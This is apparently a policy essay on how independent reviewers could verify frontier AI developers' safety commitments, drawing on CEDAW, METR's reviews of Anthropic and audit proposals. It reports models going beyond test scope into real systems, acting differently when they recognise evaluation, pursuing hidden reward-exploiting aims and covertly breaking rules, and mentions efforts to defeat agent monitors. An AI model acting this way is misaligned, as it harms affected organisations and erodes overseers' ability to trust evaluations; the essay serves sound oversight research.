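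An AI review body could also collect better evidence about its own usefulness than CEDAW has. It should always check the most important commitments, but it could choose others at random for close examination and compare what happened to them with what happened to those it didn't choose. Developers' frameworks contain hundreds of commitments, so this would tell researchers more than reviewing only some of the roughly dozen frontier developers, which would tell them very little. The body would have to keep the selection secret until each review began, or companies would prepare only the commitments they knew it would examine.

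## What cannot be checked without access to the models

Reviewers can judge only what they can see, however carefully they choose which commitments to examine. The CEDAW Committee can usually see a good deal, because a law that discriminates against women is public, courts apply it in the open, and the women it harms can describe its effects. Anyone can compare a government's report with the statute to check that it describes the law accurately.

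An AI model is a file of billions of numbers, and even its developer cannot tell from them what the model will do. The developer has to test the model, and those tests may miss a dangerous ability. Much of the relevant evidence also stays inside the company, including test results, logs of what AI agents have done, and the behaviour of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, covers an internal model, identified only as Model 2, that the public could not try.

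Ordinary use of a released model reveals little about its worst behaviour. In a hacking exercise, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards included in Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A customer using a version with safeguards would have been unlikely to see this behaviour.

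Nine in 43 is a high rate, and rarer behaviour is much easier to miss. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, and the runs are independent, a reviewer who does 43 runs has a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999 to the power of 43). The reviewer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If a company's agents carried out millions of tasks, the behaviour would occur thousands of times.

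### Levels of technical access

A reviewer with query access sends a model questions or tasks, usually through a software interface like the one customers use, and studies the answers. This can prove that the model is able to do something, but not that it is unable to, because a better prompt, better tools or more time might have changed the result. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because Anthropic had shared a little extra evidence.

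Queries provide the weakest support for claims that a model cannot do something. This is a serious limitation because most safety frameworks require extra protections only above a danger threshold, so a company that releases a model without those protections is making such a claim.

Reviewers with access to a model's internals can examine its weights, the numbers that make it up, and watch the patterns of activity inside it as it works. They can also retrain a copy to see whether it has abilities that it does not normally show. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how much this access helps. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with a model that had been trained to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the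 aim. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Because only one team was limited to queries, the experiment cannot show that queries always fail. It also does not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

Reviewers may also be able to read internal test results, logs and minutes, and question the staff involved. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on such evidence, including existing documents, written answers and interviews. This evidence shows how a company reached its conclusion about a model, but the conclusion can still be wrong if the company's tests were poor.

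| What the reviewer has | Publication claims | Process claims | Model claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Can settle most | Can settle few | Can settle almost none |
| Queries | Add little | Add little | Can prove that a model has an ability or that a safeguard fails, but not the opposite |
| Model internals | Add little | Add little | Give better evidence about hidden abilities and tendencies, short of proof |
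| Internal documents and staff | Can show whether a disclosure is complete | Can settle most | Show whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion |

A reviewer may have any one of these without the others. Someone with every internal document might never have been able to query the model, and someone with the weights might not know which version the company is running.

### When a model recognises a test

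Even unlimited testing can mislead, because models can often tell a test from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people did better with transcripts of AI agents at work than with ordinary chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, and newer models are probably better at this.

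A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem for reviewers only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that being aware of a test made the model less likely to act covertly than being unaware of it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at spotting tests.

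METR (2026) raised the same concern about a more recent model in March, after reviewing an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of its alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developer intends. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

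Access to a model's internals allows a partial check on whether the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some cases. An outsider who could only query the model could not have run that experiment.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A model that behaves well in realistic tests might therefore still behave badly when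 it wrongly believes it is in a simulation.

Governments change their behaviour under scrutiny too, as Schmidt's study of the Universal Periodic Review found. But women still live under a government after its reviewers leave, and can report whether the changes lasted. With an AI model, the nearest substitute for those reports is the developer's record of the model's ordinary use, which outsiders can see only if the developer or a court lets them.

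### Splitting a commitment into its claims

Suppose a developer promises not to deploy a model above a given threshold without specified safeguards. It keeps this promise if the model is below the threshold, or if the safeguards are running and work. To check which of these is true, a reviewer has to examine at least seven claims.

| Claim | Kind | Could published documents settle it? | Could internal documents and interviews settle it? |
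|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the required safeguards were public before the decision | Publication | Yes, if old versions survive | Yes |
| The company ran the tests it had promised | Process | No | Yes |
| The right people saw the results and approved the release | Process | No | Mostly |
| Nobody deployed the model earlier, for example inside the company | Process | No | Mostly, once "deploy" has a clear meaning |
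| The safeguards were running wherever people could use the model | Process | No | Partly |
| The model was below the threshold | Model | No | No |
| The safeguards stop the misuse they are meant to stop | Model | No | No |

A committee with only published documents could settle one of the seven claims. With internal documents and interviews, it could settle three more in most cases. To settle the last two claims, it would need tests of the model and its safeguards.

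A company's staff may be mistaken about whether its safeguards are running. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Classifiers are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The discovery led Anthropic to revise its earlier view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Until then, honest staff could have told a reviewer that the classifiers were working. Regular attempts to get forbidden material past the classifiers would have been a better check than interviews.

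The claim that the model was below the threshold matters most, because a company that concludes this does not have to defend any safeguards. OpenAI made a claim of this kind when it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the long-range autonomy that would have triggered extra protections. A company under pressure to release has a strong reason to read ambiguous test results as below the threshold.

Proving a breach can be much easier than proving compliance. If the company's own records show that a model was above the threshold and its logs show that the safeguards were off, the reviewer does not need to test anything.

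### What METR found with access to Anthropic

In 2026 METR published several reviews of Anthropic's claims, with very different amounts of access. Its May review (METR, 2026) covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, partly based on a survey about how people used its model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to support much, and noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR called the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

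In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a different part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on the danger that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because of the limits of the models' abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

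A reader of only the public version could have reached the same conclusion for the wrong reason. If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, it will rise as they improve, whereas strong monitoring would also have offered some protection against later models.

An outside request can also lead a company to evidence it has missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in which Claude had entered real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had overlooked, containing the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

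METR's longest published assessment of Anthropic concerned the speed of the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

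Part of this estimate comes from an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. After October 2025 the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Scores for unreleased models made a lasting change of pace easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

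*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how METR also compared Anthropic's public report from August with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

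The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

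The public cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

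The October reviewers worked under stricter terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto their whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. By November METR had seen far more, and had to keep far more of it secret. Deeper access can therefore help a reviewer reach a better answer while leaving the public with less of the evidence for it.

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all three reviews. Its access still mattered, because a committee reading only the public version would have had no evidence of the weak monitoring or of the gap between the public and private estimates of acceleration. Both affect how far to trust the company's next report.

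### Proposals for closer review

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes the most modest proposal, which is that an independent outsider assess whether a company is complying with its own framework. It sets out options, from minimalist to comprehensive, for who should do the review, what information they should see, and how much to publish and when. Such a review suits claims about process, and goes well beyond the scorecards that outside groups compile from public documents. But the standard is the company's own framework, and a company can comply with a vague framework without doing very much.

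Illinois will require an audit of this general kind from 2028. Its frontier AI law, SB 315, obliges large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The auditor can check whether a company published its framework and followed it, but can test claims about the model only if the framework states them precisely enough.

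*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits that would examine the whole company, including its information security and internal use of AI, and judge it against the law and industry best practice as well as its own promises. The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence an audit can give.

- At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. They recommend this as the baseline for all frontier AI.
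- Level 2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

A committee that only read published reports, as the CEDAW Committee mostly does, would fall short of level 1. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Such conclusions would suit AI better than findings that stand until the next review. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, and would gain from more demand for audits, but they also know better than most people what the work involves.

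Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside the developer's offices, with access similar to that of employees who do similar assessments. In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

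Charnock and colleagues recommend far more than short visits by one or two people. They want evaluators to have a continuous presence and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Evaluators would first examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. The company would have to give a reason whenever it refused a request for information. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and then to a government agency if that body didn't address them.

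This approach reviews the company rather than each new model. METR has moved in the same direction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. In June, METR (2026) reported that deeper access had let it make firmer statements about risk, and that regular company-wide assessments looked more promising than one for each release.

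| Proposal | What reviewers examine | How often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review (Homewood and colleagues) | Whether the company follows its own framework | Several options | Accepts the company's standard |
| Illinois audit | Compliance with the state's rules on frameworks | Every year from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor |
| Audit at assurance level 2 (Brundage and colleagues) | The whole company, using non-public evidence | Regularly and after major changes | Cannot rule out serious deception |
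| Embedded assessment (Charnock and colleagues) | Live systems, documents and staff | Continuously | Rests on promises that companies can withdraw |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that the company would host embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. These promises are themselves safety commitments, and outsiders can check the simplest part by asking the evaluators whether they have been let in.

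The European Commission can require access to a model and fine a provider that refuses. In that respect its power is stronger than embedded assessment, which currently depends on the company's consent, much as the Committee's inquiry visits depend on the government's. But an evaluator already working inside the company when something goes wrong does not have to spend months negotiating a visit.

### Secrecy, security, cost and independence

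Redactions make a review harder to trust, as Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted in METR's case. Brinsa reports that he defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid teaching rivals how to speed up their own research. The argument has some force, because publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the danger that the review was meant to measure. But a company can use the same argument to hide an embarrassing fact, and in November Anthropic decided for itself what to remove.

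METR negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, which is a useful minimum. Charnock and colleagues would limit redactions to sensitive information and leave editorial control with the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full text. Letting a regulator with the full text decide disputed redactions would be better still. Readers would then rely on two organisations that had seen the evidence, the evaluator and the regulator, instead of one, and neither would be the company under review.

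Security is a better reason to limit where reviewers work than to keep them out. Sending a model's weights to an outside laboratory would create another place where they could be stolen, but reviewers working on the developer's premises need not take a copy away. Reviewers on site will also see information unrelated to their task. To address this, Charnock and colleagues propose vetting and supervising them, limiting what they can take with them, and requiring them to wait before working for a competitor. Inspectors already enter nuclear power stations and banks under similar arrangements.

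The cost of review can be estimated from METR's assessment at Anthropic, which took about 27 person-weeks for one broad question. Reviewing twelve developers on one such question twice a year would occupy about 14 people full-time, and five questions would need about 70. If each person cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $35 million a year, or roughly $3 million for each developer. That is about 0.6% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California treats a developer as large. It would probably be harder to find 70 qualified people who do not already work for a developer than to pay them.

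Lack of independence is the most difficult objection to answer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and holds only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. During the November assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

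METR took no payment for that assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it published conclusions that were awkward for the company. That is good evidence that its staff can be critical, but it does not resolve the point about authority, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Evaluators would be in a similar position only if the law gave them a right of entry and somebody other than the developer chose them. The rules on job changes and financial interests that Brundage and colleagues propose would help in either case.

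### How far documents and interviews can go

A defender of the CEDAW model could reply that all this concerns a minority of what developers promise. Developers also promise to publish frameworks, run tests before a release, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and tell the board about serious risks. A committee could check most of these publication and process claims without access to a model, by reading records and questioning the people who were there.

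METR's own work supports this reply surprisingly well. According to Brinsa, its evaluators neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models during the November assessment. They relied on records and interviews, and still found that the August report had understated the acceleration. The October review used only an internal document. In the Hugging Face case, the incidents that OpenAI had not made public came to light because the California Attorney General asked questions, and he did not have to test the agents.

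But these were internal records, which the CEDAW Committee could not have demanded. METR saw them because Anthropic agreed, and the Attorney General saw them because the law allowed him to investigate. A committee without the company's agreement or a legal power to investigate would have only the published material, which settled one of the seven claims that the commitment was split into.

Records are also limited by what the developer measured and how well. METR could work without the unreleased models because Anthropic had already run the benchmarks and kept the scores. If a developer had never tested for a particular danger, its files would contain nothing about it, and staff could answer every question truthfully without revealing it. A committee with full access to documents and staff could check most of what a developer promises to do, but it would still depend on the developer's tests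 to know whether a model was below the danger threshold, and so whether it needed the promised safeguards.
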